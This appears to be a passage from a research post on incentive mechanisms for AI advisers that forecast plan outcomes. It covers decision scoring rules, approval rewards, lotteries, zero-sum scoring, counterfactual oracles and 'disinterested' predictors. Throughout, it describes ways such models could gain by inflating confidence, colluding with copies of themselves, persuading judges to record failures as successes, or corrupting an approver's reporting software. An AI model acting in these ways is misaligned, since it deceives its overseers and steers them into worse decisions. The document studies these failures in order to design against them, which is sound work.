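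The accuracy reward has to be small compared with the share. With a 10% share and options that differ by at least 10 in expected value, the score can be worth at most 1, while the share pays anything from 0 to 10. A model in training would have to learn to forecast accurately even though luck in each project's outcome would usually change its total payment much more than the score would. The approver also has to know the minimum difference in expected value between the options before it hears the forecasts.

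Boeken and colleagues' other solution needs repeated results instead of a gap. The bias toward predictable plans comes from $p(1-p)$, the average squared error of a perfect forecast. Suppose the approver carries out the chosen plan at two separate sites, with the same chance of success at each. In this case, their formula sets the penalty at $(1-q)^2$ if both succeed, $q^2$ if both fail and $-q(1-q)$ if only one succeeds. The average penalty is then exactly $(q-p)^2$.

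An honest forecaster therefore expects no penalty, whichever plan the approver picks. If the developers add a common share of any size, the forecaster strictly prefers to propose the best plan and to be honest about it. The limit that Oesterheld and Conitzer proved does not apply here, because they assume a single result. This method suits a plan that a company can try in several branches, but not a merger or a rocket launch.

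### What happens when proposers compete

All of these results concern an adviser who receives a payment whichever option the approver picks. Suppose instead that each proposer forecasts only its own plan, the highest forecast wins, and the other proposers get nothing. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, A's proposer can claim 0.81 and expect

$$2(0.81)(0.6) - 0.81^2 \approx 0.316,$$

compared with nothing if it is honest and plan B wins. Even a forecast of 1 still earns it 0.2 on average.

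The rule does improve on the plain accuracy score, which pays A's proposer 0.6 for that forecast. A proposer now loses money if it claims more than twice its plan's true chance, so very bad plans can't win by exaggerating. Charging the winner a fee of 0.49, which equals an honest adviser's expected gain under the status quo, would keep A's proposer out. But the proposer of plan C, which has a 0.75 chance, would still expect to gain about 0.07 by claiming 0.81 and displacing plan B, so the combined payment has the same weakness as the priced share.

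The solution is again to pay every proposer for the result of whichever option the approver picks. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe one such arrangement, in which each expert submits its evidence and says what it would recommend given the others' evidence. The approver follows the majority and pays each expert by its own decision scoring rule. Honesty is then an equilibrium, though other equilibria may exist. Conversely, they prove that if an expert might know anything at all about the options, a mechanism that always leads to the best decision has to pay that expert by some proper decision scoring rule.

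The approver has more freedom in how to pay an expert who can't affect the decision. In one of their examples, one expert sometimes knows which action is best, and the approver always follows its recommendation when it gives one. The approver can then pay a second expert by an ordinary accuracy score for forecasting the result, because the second expert's report can't change the choice. Developers could use this method to get the detailed forecast that a decision scoring rule can't reward, but they would have to collect it after the approver has committed to a plan, from a model with no part in the choice.

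### A score combined with a reward for approval

In practice, developers may simply add an accuracy score to a reward for approval. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyze an agent that wants permission to act. It knows its chance of success $p$ and reports $r$. The developers weight the accuracy score by $\beta$, and approval is worth $\gamma$ to the agent. With the quadratic score, exaggerating costs the agent $\beta(r-p)^2$ on average. If the approver accepts every report above a fixed bar, an agent below the bar exaggerates when

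$$\gamma > \beta(\text{bar}-p)^2.$$

The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ measures how much approval is worth to an agent relative to accuracy. In the main example it is 0.09, which makes it worthwhile for an agent to exaggerate its chance by up to 0.3 to get approved. The approver wants to accept agents whose chance is at least 0.4. If it sets the bar at 0.4, it accepts every agent with a chance above 0.1. If it sets the bar at 0.7, agents between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, while agents below 0.4 would lose more in accuracy score than they would gain from approval. The approver then accepts exactly the agents it wants, although many of the reports are false.

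Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a suitable bar exists for every strictly proper score, as long as the value of approval is not too large. Its position depends on the score, the exchange rate and the break-even chance, but not on how common good and bad agents are. The bar can be gradual. In the example, the probability of approval can rise linearly from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at a report of 0.7. If it rises more slowly, the approver makes some mistakes, but the loss grows only with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

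They also prove that the approver can't avoid the false reports by choosing a gentler rule. Suppose it approves each plan with a probability equal to the report. At an exchange rate of 0.09, most agents would exaggerate by the same 0.045, which the approver could subtract. But an agent with a 0.1 chance of success would still get approval about 14.5% of the time. No linear rule separates good agents from bad ones, so an approver that wants to do so has to accept some dishonest reports.

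With a flat reward of 5 and a quadratic score multiplied by 10, the exchange rate is 0.5. The break-even chance is the status quo's, 0.7, and exaggerating from 0.7 to 1 lowers the expected score by only 0.09 before the multiplication. No bar works, because A's proposer would gain by claiming 1. For a bar to work, the developers would have to multiply the score by at least 56. If they multiply it by 125, the exchange rate is 0.04 and the right bar is 0.9. A's proposer would then lose 11.25 by claiming 0.9 and gain only 5, so it stays honest. But the proposers of plans B and C both claim 0.9, so the approver can't tell which plan is better.

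The bar therefore helps an approver that compares one plan at a time with a known alternative, but it doesn't help an approver that has to rank good plans. It also leaves the approver with a false forecast to use in planning.

A more serious problem for proposers is the assumption that the agent gets its accuracy score whether or not the approver accepts its report. This is plausible if rejection only means that a person supervises the work and developers can still see the outcome. If developers can score only accepted plans, a reward for approval just changes the constant $k$ in $k-(o-q)^2$, which doesn't solve the problem.

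### Do models inflate their confidence under such a reward?

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, use nearly the same payment but let the agent choose what to do as well as what to report. They prove that if some of the most valuable actions fall below the bar for approval, an agent can't always choose the most valuable action, report its confidence honestly and also get approval. It can do any two of these if a safer action is always available. For example, it can report honestly and get approval by submitting a safer but less valuable action. A proposer that did this would hold back an ambitious plan.

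Their results also show that training can produce the exaggeration in a model that never reasons about its incentives. If the model's reports vary around its true chance of success according to a normal distribution, and the score is quadratic, training pushes the reports upward on average. This is because higher reports get approval more often, while errors of the same size lower the score equally in either direction. If approval depends on a sharp cutoff, a model whose reports hardly vary might not learn to exaggerate, because a slight exaggeration lowers its score without getting it approved.

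Lovén and colleagues tested the theory in 540 configurations of best-of-N selection, in which a system draws several answers from a language model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The results strongly supported all five of their hypotheses, with effects of 1.1 to 5.35 standard deviations, although they say one of their methods exaggerates the largest effects. Two more families of open-weights models gave similar results. These results show that real models produce enough variation for selection to favor inflated confidence. They are weaker evidence about what models learn, because the selection step directly applies the payment the theory analyzes.

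One suggestion is to have a separate critic, with no stake in approval, make the forecasts. The critic has to know as much about the plan as the proposer does, and small errors affect approval decisions more than they affect the accuracy score. If the critic's typical error halves, its average accuracy penalty falls by three quarters, but the number of plans wrongly approved or rejected falls by only about half. The critic also needs a score for rejected plans, or it will have a reason to favor plans with predictable outcomes.

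The two papers disagree about the choice of score. Lovén and colleagues recommend the Brier score partly because, they say, the companion paper shows that most other scores leave the approver with an unavoidable loss. Lovén and Tarkoma now rule this out by showing that smooth approval rules can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes under any standard score. The Brier score keeps a smaller advantage because it often lets the probability of approval rise more gradually. In the main example, the logarithmic score needs a rule about 12% steeper to produce the same amount of exaggeration.

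### Canceling a known interest in the decision

The developers could restore honest reports by charging the agent for approval. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the charge must be exactly $\gamma$, the amount that approval is worth to the agent. Where a suitable bar exists, the charge makes the reports honest but doesn't improve the decisions.

Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* had already worked out this idea for any number of decisions. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor rents it. The mayor can pay a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, which cancels the outside interest and leaves only the score. Every proper payment in this setting is a proper score minus the expert's own gain. The mayor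 doesn't have to explain how she will decide, as long as she promises to subtract the right amount afterward.

If developers pay a winner-only share, canceling it means not paying it. The method is more useful for interests they can't remove, such as a proposer's better chance of staying in use after a series of approvals. Developers may know the size of such an interest only roughly, but if they know each possible gain to within a range of width $\delta$ and always subtract the middle of each range, the proposer can gain at most $\delta$ by lying.

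The developers can limit the damage further by making the score larger. Suppose the range is 0.1 and they multiply the quadratic score by 10. The expert would then lose more than it could gain by exaggerating by more than 0.1, so exaggeration can change the decision only when the plan's true chance is within 0.1 of the status quo's. The approver loses at most 10. Multiplying the score by 100 instead lowers the maximum loss to about 3.

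Human experts might refuse to take part if the subtraction left them with a loss, so an approver may have to pay them more or choose experts whose interests are close to its own. Boutilier also assumes that the outcome can be observed whatever the approver decides, as the weather can. With rival plans, only the chosen plan's outcome can be observed, so his subtraction removes the proposer's outside interest but solves none of the problems of scoring only the chosen plan.

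### Interests in the decision and influence over the grade

Raising the accuracy payment makes any fixed interest in the decision less important. It doesn't help if the adviser can influence the record used to grade it. In Della Penna's full condition for honest advice, the adviser's loss from misreporting under independent grading, $M$, must exceed the most it can gain from changing the decision, $D$, plus an allowance for this influence. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how much its own report can shift the probabilities of different grades, and $L$ how much its payment can vary with the grade. Honest advice is safe if

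$$M > D + 2L\varepsilon.$$

If the developers multiply the payment by ten, $M$ and $L$ both rise tenfold, while $D$ stays the same. Suppose they want to deter exaggerations of 0.1 under the quadratic score, where $M$ is 0.01 and $L$ is at most 1, and $D$ is 0.05. At the original scale, the condition fails even if the grading is perfectly independent. It allows an $\varepsilon$ of up to 0.0025 at ten times the scale and up to 0.00475 at a hundred times, but the limit stays below 0.005 however large the payment becomes.

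The factor of 2 covers two distortions, each of which can cause a loss of up to $L\varepsilon$. The adviser may influence its own grade, and it may tailor its report to a grader's bias. Developers can reduce both by using an independent reference to settle some payments, chosen at random. Doing this for half the payments halves the effective $\varepsilon$. Developers can also build in a limit on how much the grader's output may depend on the adviser's report. Della Penna considers such a limit necessary because outside tests can't reliably detect small amounts of influence when grades are complex.

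His condition takes $M$ as given, so developers still need a payment rule under which misreporting reduces the adviser's expected payment. A decision scoring rule does this for the chosen plan's expected value. It does so for the plan's other risks only if the options differ by a known amount or the approver can observe the same plan more than once.

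## Making accuracy scores indifferent to which plan is chosen

A decision scoring rule keeps an adviser honest by giving it a stake in the plan's success. An approver may prefer forecasts from a model without such a stake, perhaps because nobody can put a value on success. In that case, the model's expected reward must not depend on which plan its forecasts lead the approver to favor. Developers can try to arrange this by having the approver choose partly at random, by scoring forecasters against each other, by asking for the forecast only after the decision, or by keeping the effects of forecasts out of training.

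### Choosing partly at random

Under an ordinary accuracy score, a proposer wants the approver to pick its plan because it gets no score otherwise. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) solves this with a lottery. The approver gives every option some chance of being carried out, and the proposer's score is divided by the chance of the option that was carried out. An unlikely option therefore seldom produces a score, but the score is large when it does.

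Suppose the approver gives the option with the highest forecast a chance of 0.98 and each of the other two a chance of 0.01. If A's proposer honestly forecasts 0.6, plan B is the favorite, and A's proposer expects

$$0.01 \times \frac{0.76}{0.01} = 0.76.$$

If it claims 0.81 and makes plan A the favorite, it expects

$$0.98 \times \frac{0.716}{0.98} = 0.716.$$

The chance cancels out in both cases, so the proposer gains nothing from being the favorite and loses 0.044 by making the false forecast. The same reasoning applies to a single forecaster that covers every option. Its expected pay is the sum of its expected scores for all the options, as if the approver carried out every one, so it has no reason to prefer predictable plans.

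Chen and colleagues compare the approver to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. Students will neglect questions the assistant is unlikely to grade, unless those questions count for correspondingly more when graded.

The lottery also removes the incentive to misstate prices in decision markets. In the hiring example, the trader pushed down developer B's price because correcting developer A's price from 60% to 70% paid only if the manager hired A. With a lottery, that correction earns 0.01 on average whichever developer is the favorite, and pushing B's price from 80% down to 69% would cost the trader about 0.012.

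The approver can read all the forecasts before it sets each option's chance of being chosen. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters don't need to know these chances in advance. They only have to trust that every option's chance will be above zero.

### "If chosen" and "if carried out"

A forecast of what happens *if the approver chooses* a plan can differ from a forecast of what happens *if somebody carries it out*. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a post by the blogger Dynomight, illustrates this with two coins. (Futarchy is Robin Hanson's name for governing by decision markets.) Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that this is heads. Each coin has a market, the coin with the higher price is flipped, and bets on the other are refunded.

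Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for coin B if they expect somebody to discover its true nature before the markets close. If coin B turns out to always land tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back. They lose only if the market picks coin B and it lands tails, which is unlikely once people know what it is. Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that somebody ran this as a real market and revealed coin B's nature a day before the close. Until then, traders had priced coin B well above coin A.

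Forecasts for plans can go wrong in the same way. If the approver will inspect plan A and accept it only when the inspection finds no serious flaw, its chance of success given acceptance is higher than it would be without the inspection. Dynomight proves that if bets are refunded whenever the final price is too low, no payout formula based on the price paid, the final price and the outcome will always make traders bid what they believe.

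A lottery with weighted scores solves the problem. Suppose everyone learns before the draw whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails, and the lottery gives it a 0.99 chance of being flipped if it always lands heads and a 0.01 chance if it always lands tails. Without weights, the best forecast of heads for someone who reported before the discovery would be 0.993, because nearly every flip that counted would be of an always-heads coin. With weights, the rare flips of an always-tails coin count about a hundred times as much as flips of an always-heads coin, and the best forecast is 0.59.

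Hanson agrees that random decisions remove the bias, but he thinks there are easier ways to avoid it. The bias arises only when new information arrives after people set prices but before the decision. An approver can therefore avoid it by sharing what it knows before collecting forecasts and then deciding at once. If the approver isn't sure when it will want to decide, it can treat waiting as one more option.

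### What the lottery costs

In the example, getting honest forecasts lowers the approver's average payoff only slightly, from 80 to 79.7. The loss is much larger if one of the options is terrible. A 1% chance of carrying out a plan that would lose 10,000 lowers the average by about 100, which is more than the whole project is worth. The approver can exclude such a plan in advance only if it recognizes the danger without the forecasts. Lowering the plan's chance to one in 100,000 reduces the average loss to about 0.1, but then the developers have to multiply the score by 100,000.

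Large multipliers make the rewards very noisy. When plan A is not the favorite, its honest proposer receives nothing 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it receives 84 if the plan succeeds and 64 if it fails. Developers would have to average about 30,000 decisions before the random variation in the proposer's mean reward fell to 0.044, the penalty for claiming 0.81. If they subtract a typical score, such as 0.76, from the actual score before dividing by the plan's chance of being chosen, they need only about 500. The subtraction doesn't change the incentives, because it lowers the expected reward by the same amount whichever plan is the favorite.

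Capping the rewards instead brings back the incentive to persuade. With a cap of 10 and no subtraction, plan A's proposer has an expected reward of 0.1 if plan A is not the favorite, but 0.716 if it makes plan A the favorite by claiming 0.81.

For human forecasters, the multiplier can also cause large losses. Wang and Pfeiffer give the example of a trader who raises the forecast for one option from 0.5 to 0.88 in a market with a logarithmic score. If the option is carried out and fails, the trader loses about 1.43 divided by the probability that the option was chosen, which is about 2.9 if that probability was one half and 143 if it was 1%. Wang and Pfeiffer design a market in which traders buy securities and can't lose more than they paid, but the operator of that market can't know its own maximum loss in advance.

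The approver must also follow the lottery's result. If the draw selects plan A, the approver has to go ahead and lose 20, despite having already read that plan B is better. If forecasters expect the approver to redraw whenever it dislikes the result, plan A has no real chance of being chosen and there is no score to multiply. Chen and colleagues concede that the commitment may not be credible. Hudson adds that human decision-makers may not know the exact probability that they would take each action. The method seems best suited to small, frequent decisions where a computer can do the draw.

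### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's own solution lets the approver always take the plan it prefers. At least two forecasters each forecast every option. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others:

$$S_i = s(q_i, o) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(q_j, o),$$

where $n$ is the number of forecasters and $q_i$ is forecaster $i$'s forecast for the option that the approver carries out. The payments always add up to zero. With two forecasters and the quadratic score, the first expects

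$$(q_2 - p)^2 - (q_1 - p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$, which made predictable plans attractive, has canceled because both forecasters' scores contain it.

The approver also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the approver is "optimistic", meaning it believes the most favorable forecast for each option and then picks the option that looks best.

His main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true chances. Under that assumption, the approver picks the best plan in every equilibrium, and every forecaster is honest about that plan. The proof starts from the fact that nobody can expect to beat an honest forecast. A forecaster who is honest about every option therefore expects a payment of at least zero, whatever the approver picks. Since the payments add up to zero, all the forecasters must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.

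Suppose one forecaster claims 0.81 for plan A and the approver picks it. The rival forecaster can forecast 0.6 for plan A without changing the decision, because the approver uses the higher number. The rival then expects to win 0.044. If a forecaster instead understates plan B's chance at 0.5, the rival can forecast 0.8. The approver then chooses plan B, and the rival expects to win 0.09. Neither lie can be part of an equilibrium, because in both cases the rival expects to win more than zero.

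Forecasts for rejected plans don't count toward anyone's score, but competition between forecasters limits how inaccurate they can be. If one forecaster put plan A's chance at 0.2, its rival could claim 0.81, get plan A chosen and expect to win $0.4^2 - 0.21^2 \approx 0.116$. An approver that wants strictly honest forecasts for rejected plans can add some randomness to its choice. Unlike Chen and colleagues' lottery, this random choice can exclude any plan the approver would never carry out.

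The method also works when there are many plans. The approver can ask the forecasters to compare one half of the plans with the other, keep the better half and repeat, so a thousand plans take about ten comparisons. Hudson shows that only zero-sum scores can achieve this result without treating some outcomes as better than others. He concludes that such incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

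### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in the simulation where plain accuracy training had taught a network to influence the decision. Eight variables describe the situation, and each action has eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated network determines the true probabilities of those outcomes, and the simulated approver's preferences are also randomly generated.

He tried two versions. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, he used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two different forecasts from the same model. Both versions became more accurate about the chosen actions and across all actions, and the approver's results kept improving after they had leveled off under plain accuracy training.

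A second experiment started from models that had already learned to influence the decision. Competition between identical copies reduced this behavior about as much as training that ignored the forecasts' effect on the decision, which makes sense because the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way. Competition between different forecasts worked faster and led to higher accuracy and better results for the approver. Hudson suspects this is because the approver tried a wider range of actions.

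The results changed little when he used the Brier score, had the approver average the forecasts, added more forecasters, or trained the model on historical data first. But dropout only adds random differences between two forecasts from the same model. It doesn't give one forecaster important information that the other lacks, so these experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the forecasters know different things.

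### When one forecaster knows more than its rival

Suppose plan A's true chance of success is 0.6, plan B's is 0.65, and both plans are better than the status quo. One forecaster knows both chances. Its rival is right about plan B but puts plan A's chance at 0.3. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the approver picks plan B, and neither forecaster wins anything because both are right about that plan.

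If the better-informed forecaster claims 0.66 for plan A, the approver picks plan A. The forecaster then expects

$$(0.3 - 0.6)^2 - (0.66 - 0.6)^2 \approx 0.086,$$

and the approver loses 5. This is the same move that keeps a forecaster from understating a rejected plan, except that here it exploits an honest mistake. It works whenever the rival's error about the worse plan is larger than the exaggeration needed to get that plan chosen, as long as the rival is right about the better one.

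The approver would have trouble noticing the inflated forecast. Over a hundred decisions like this one, plan A would succeed about 60 times against a forecast of 66, and chance alone often produces a gap that large. Averaging the forecasts makes the problem worse, because the better-informed forecaster could then report an honest 0.6 for plan A and a false 0.24 for plan B. The averages would be 0.45 and 0.445, so the approver would pick plan A, and the forecaster would win the full 0.09 with no penalty for lying about plan B.

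Sharing evidence before forecasting would help, but a forecaster gains only from its rival's mistakes, so it has a reason to withhold its own evidence. Hudson calls the shared-knowledge assumption the main theoretical gap and considers it less worrying when both forecasters are part of the same model. The assumption is a serious problem for rival proposers, because each probably knows more about its own plan than anyone else does.

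### Collusion between forecasters

Using copies of one model reduces the differences in knowledge but makes collusion easier. Two forecasters can't raise or lower their total payment by colluding, because it is always zero. If both claim 0.9 for plan A, the approver picks it, their errors cancel, and each expects a payment of zero, the same as if both had been honest. Even a small common interest in getting plan A approved would then be enough to make them lie.

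Either forecaster could win 0.09 from the other on average by forecasting 0.6 instead, which is why the theorem rules out this pair of lies as an equilibrium. But copies of one model might reasonably expect each other to give the same answer. If a third forecaster from a different developer honestly forecast 0.6, it would win 0.09 on average and the two colluders would each lose 0.045. The optimistic approver would still pick plan A that time, but training would discourage the two from colluding again.

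### Separating the recommendation from the forecast

Another solution is to divide the work between two systems. One recommends a plan and receives a share of the result. Once the approver has committed to the recommendation, the other forecasts how the plan will turn out and is scored on accuracy. This extends Oesterheld and Conitzer's example of a second expert whose report can't affect the decision.

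With a 10% share, the recommender does best to recommend plan B. The forecaster then does best to report its true estimate for plan B, because its score depends only on plan B's result. The forecaster can also describe the full range of possible results, which a decision scoring rule generally can't reward.

The two systems don't need the same information. In the example where zero-sum scoring failed, a recommender that had the true probabilities would expect 6.5 from plan B and 6 from plan A, so it would recommend plan B. The other system's mistake about plan A wouldn't matter because nobody would ask it about that plan.

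However, the forecaster's knowledge can't improve the choice of plan either. Suppose the forecaster believes that plan B has a 0.65 chance of success, and that the approver will return to the status quo if the forecast is below 0.7. If the forecaster gets no score when plan B is canceled, it expects a score of 0 from an honest forecast and 0.77 from claiming 0.7. If its 0.65 estimate is right, the approver loses 5 by going ahead. The approver therefore has to use the forecast only to decide how to carry out the plan, such as how much insurance to buy, and not whether to go ahead.

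Asking for the forecasts first, so that the recommender can use them, again gives the forecaster a reason to prefer predictable plans. It could gain by making a plan with a 0.1 chance of success look better than plan B. The recommender has an incentive not to be misled, since its share would fall from 8 to 1. But that incentive protects the approver only if the recommender knows enough to doubt the forecasts.

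Developers can combine what the two systems know more safely by having the recommender state plan B's chance of success along with its recommendation, and rewarding the forecaster for improving on that estimate. A decision scoring rule sets the recommender's own reward. If the recommender gives 0.8 and the forecaster correctly gives 0.7, the forecaster's expected reward is 0.01. The approver then has a better estimate but still can't use it to choose.

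Separating the roles also requires someone to put a value on the result, since the recommender receives a share of it. Zero-sum scoring requires only that the approver can rank the forecasts. It also works for an approver that doesn't rank plans by expected value, such as one that refuses any plan with more than a 1% chance of disaster.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Even after a plan is chosen, a forecast can affect how people carry it out. A low forecast might lead the approver to add staff, which would raise the chance of success. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoid this by scoring a forecast only when nobody reads it. They call such a forecaster a counterfactual oracle.

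In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the result and scores the hidden answer. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends before people read the answer. The oracle therefore gains nothing by influencing readers, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume an oracle intelligent enough to talk its way out of confinement if that would increase its reward, and their argument holds as long as the oracle can't manipulate the automated scoring.

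They tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed base profit. If the prediction was public, the company earned 70% of its base profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a base profit of 6 and a public prediction of 6 would earn 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in the episodes where nobody saw the prediction, but not in the others. An oracle scored on its public predictions would instead learn to predict 10.5 for that company, the only public prediction that would come true.

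An oracle can advise on a choice between plans only if people sometimes carry out those plans when its answer is erased. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work produces a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is erased.

Suppose erasures happen in 3% of decisions, and the approver then picks one of the three plans at random. In the other 97%, it reads the forecasts and picks plan B. Plan B then has a 0.98 chance of being chosen and the others have 0.01 each, as in Chen and colleagues' lottery, and the average value is again 79.7. The forecasts can't affect the chances during an erasure, so developers don't have to divide the scores by those chances. The approver may also find it easier to carry out a random plan if it hasn't just read that the plan is bad. However, the oracle learns from only 3% of decisions.

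Having several proposers complicates this. If the approver responds to the erasure of one proposer's forecast by asking a second proposer the same question, the first will predict a world in which people act on the second's answer. An erasure would therefore need to hide all the proposers' forecasts at once.

Later variants use fewer real erasures or simpler training. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong concludes that a plain sequence predictor can replace the reward-driven oracle.

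A model trained with no reward for influencing people may still take its influence into account. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the safest oracle would ignore every effect of its own predictions, but such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody knows how to design training that would make it more likely. Counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that they ignore these effects.

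### A predictor with no stake in its forecasts

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that the right training can make this blindness likely. They would train a model on a fixed set of records until its answers approach the probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would give on the same evidence. No training signal may reward, penalize or select the model because of what happens when people use its answers. They call such a model "disinterested". It receives no reward after training ends, so it has no selection gain.

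The training data must distinguish facts from claims. If a proposer claims that plan A has a 90% chance of success, the data records only that the proposer made this claim. The model must separately estimate whether it is true. This is meant to keep the model from imitating persuasive writers or telling people what they want to hear.

The model may still predict the effects of its own forecasts. For the company with a base profit of 6, the model could predict a profit of 6 if nothing is published and $4.2 + 0.6q$ if a forecast of $q$ is published. The software around the model would then publish 10.5, the forecast that stays correct after people read it. If several forecasts stay correct, the software must choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit, for example by preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

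Hudson warned that a model trained only on historical questions might start to pursue its score once it could influence outcomes. Bengio and colleagues answer this worry with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous model:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R.$$

To define $R$, they group models by how well each fits the training objective. $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous models in any group before training starts, and $C$ limits how much training can increase that fraction within a group. They expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the predictor that should stop it to misjudge 100 safety-critical messages per user. If 1% of models made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would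 be $10^{-20000}$. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence.

The bound follows easily from its assumptions, so the argument depends mostly on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. A search for dangerous models could show that a proposed value of $R$ is too low, but finding none would not prove the value right. The argument also requires that nobody chose the data or the model's starting assumptions to steer its forecasts toward harm. So far it covers only a single predictor, not several that interact. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

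One objection is that any capable system trained to reduce its prediction error might learn to make the world more predictable. The reply is that the error comes only from fixed past data, which a forecast about the future can't change. Results from after deployment may be used as ordinary observations in a later training run, but not as a reward.

Another objection is that a model with goals of its own might arise by chance. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a model could cause serious harm only through a rare pattern of coordinated errors, which training does not favor. A third objection is that a model may have learned things that its answers don't reveal. The design requires the model to state its reasons as explicit claims and checks whether their probabilities are consistent. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since a model could have learned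 things that it can't express in words.

The safety theorem is less relevant to choosing between plans A and B, because a single false forecast is enough to make the approver pick the wrong plan. Such a mistake doesn't need the coordination that makes dangerous models rare. The theorem gives no reason to expect that fewer than, say, 1% of models overrate plan A by enough to change the decision. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest mistakes, but under their training rules no reward pushes those mistakes toward getting plans approved.

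To preserve that advantage, the rules forbid the common practice of choosing among versions of a model by comparing how accurate their forecasts were after deployment. If a company tried several versions on its own projects and kept the one with the most accurate forecasts, it would favor any version that had steered the company toward predictable plans. It can instead compare the versions on past projects that none of them could have influenced.

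## Fallible judges and models trained on their verdicts

The calculations for plans A and B assume that the approver understands every forecast and can tell how well the chosen plan turned out. Real approvers make mistakes in both. A share payment relies on the approver's judgment after the decision, because someone has to value the result. An approver that chooses by comparing forecasts has to judge before the decision which one describes the better plan. A proposer can exploit mistakes at either point, and training on fallible judgments can teach a model to do so.

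### Persuasion after the outcome

Under the common share, no proposer gains from getting a worse plan approved, because each receives 10% of the realized value. But if the approver decides what counts as success, each proposer really receives 10% of the value that the approver *records*. Let $T(x)$ be the average amount by which a proposer can raise the recorded value of plan $x$ by arguing about its result. The proposer then expects

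$$c\,[V(x) + T(x)].$$

If $T$ is the same for every plan, the proposer still prefers the best one. It prefers a worse plan $x$ to a better plan $y$ when $T(x) - T(y)$ is greater than $V(y) - V(x)$.

Suppose plan B is to build a bridge, which either opens or doesn't, and plan A is a reorganization with vague goals. If a proposer could persuade the approver to count 60% of plan A's failures as successes, plan A's average recorded value would rise from 60 to 84. Every proposer would then expect to earn 8.4 from plan A and 8 from plan B, although plan A is really worth 20 less than plan B.

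An accuracy score has the same weakness. A forecaster that expects the record to be inflated can forecast 0.84 for plan A and 0.8 for plan B. The approver then picks plan A, which gives the forecaster an expected score of 0.866, compared with 0.84 for plan B. The forecaster's track record will also look well calibrated, because plan A will be recorded as a success 84% of the time. Both schemes therefore favor plans whose failures are easy to explain away.

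Developers can guard against this by grading the proposer against a record it can't influence. Della Penna describes scoring an adviser by $v(a, y)$, the value of the recommended action $a$ given an independent record $y$ of what happened. The adviser gets this score whether or not the approver follows the recommendation, so it gains nothing by being persuasive. But somebody has to write down the function $v$, and the record has to show what the recommended action would have achieved, as a weather record does for a decision about where to hold a ceremony.

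### Oesterheld and Hudson on what people can judge

Hudson objects to shares partly because it is often difficult to specify the approver's values. In an exchange with Oesterheld about an early version of zero-sum scoring, he went further, arguing that developers who could specify those values properly wouldn't need forecasters, because they could train an AI to pursue the values directly.

Oesterheld rejected the premise that someone must write down in advance what every possible result would be worth. The approver only has to judge how good the actual result was. It can also keep the choice of plan, because a forecaster can describe the likely results of every plan and let the approver pick the plan it likes best. A decision scoring rule can then pay the forecaster based on the value its forecast implied and the value the approver obtained.

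This answers the objection as stated, but it is less convincing for training, which may need thousands of graded results. Developers would probably have to replace the approver's opinion with a formula or with a model that imitates it, and a proposer could learn to exploit the errors in either.

Hudson's other objection is that paying a share can fail if the outcome changes what the approver values or its ability to report honestly. For example, a plan might move the approver's internal reporting to software that the proposer controls, and the approver might then sincerely report a value of 100 for a failed project. Waiting until after the outcome doesn't help, because the plan has corrupted the report by then. Oesterheld's reply doesn't answer this objection, but the objection also applies to accuracy scores, which need a record of what happened too. Forecasters would score best by predicting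 the corrupted record. Choosing by forecasts does give the approver a chance to notice the danger before it accepts the plan, provided that a forecast mentions it.

Oesterheld also argued that forecasts are harder to judge than results. A full forecast for a realistic plan gives probabilities for an enormous number of possible results. To compare two forecasts by expected value, the approver in effect has to value all of those results, while paying a share requires valuing only the one that occurs. People also make systematic mistakes about risk. He therefore worried that judging forecasts would favor plans whose forecasts *look* good and so give models more reason to deceive, much as training on human approval does.

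Hudson wants the approver to see the forecasts and make the choice. He considers this much safer than having a formula choose according to a specified set of values because, unlike a person comparing forecasts, a formula pushes consistently toward results it overvalues. He acknowledges that this assumes a solution to the separate problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

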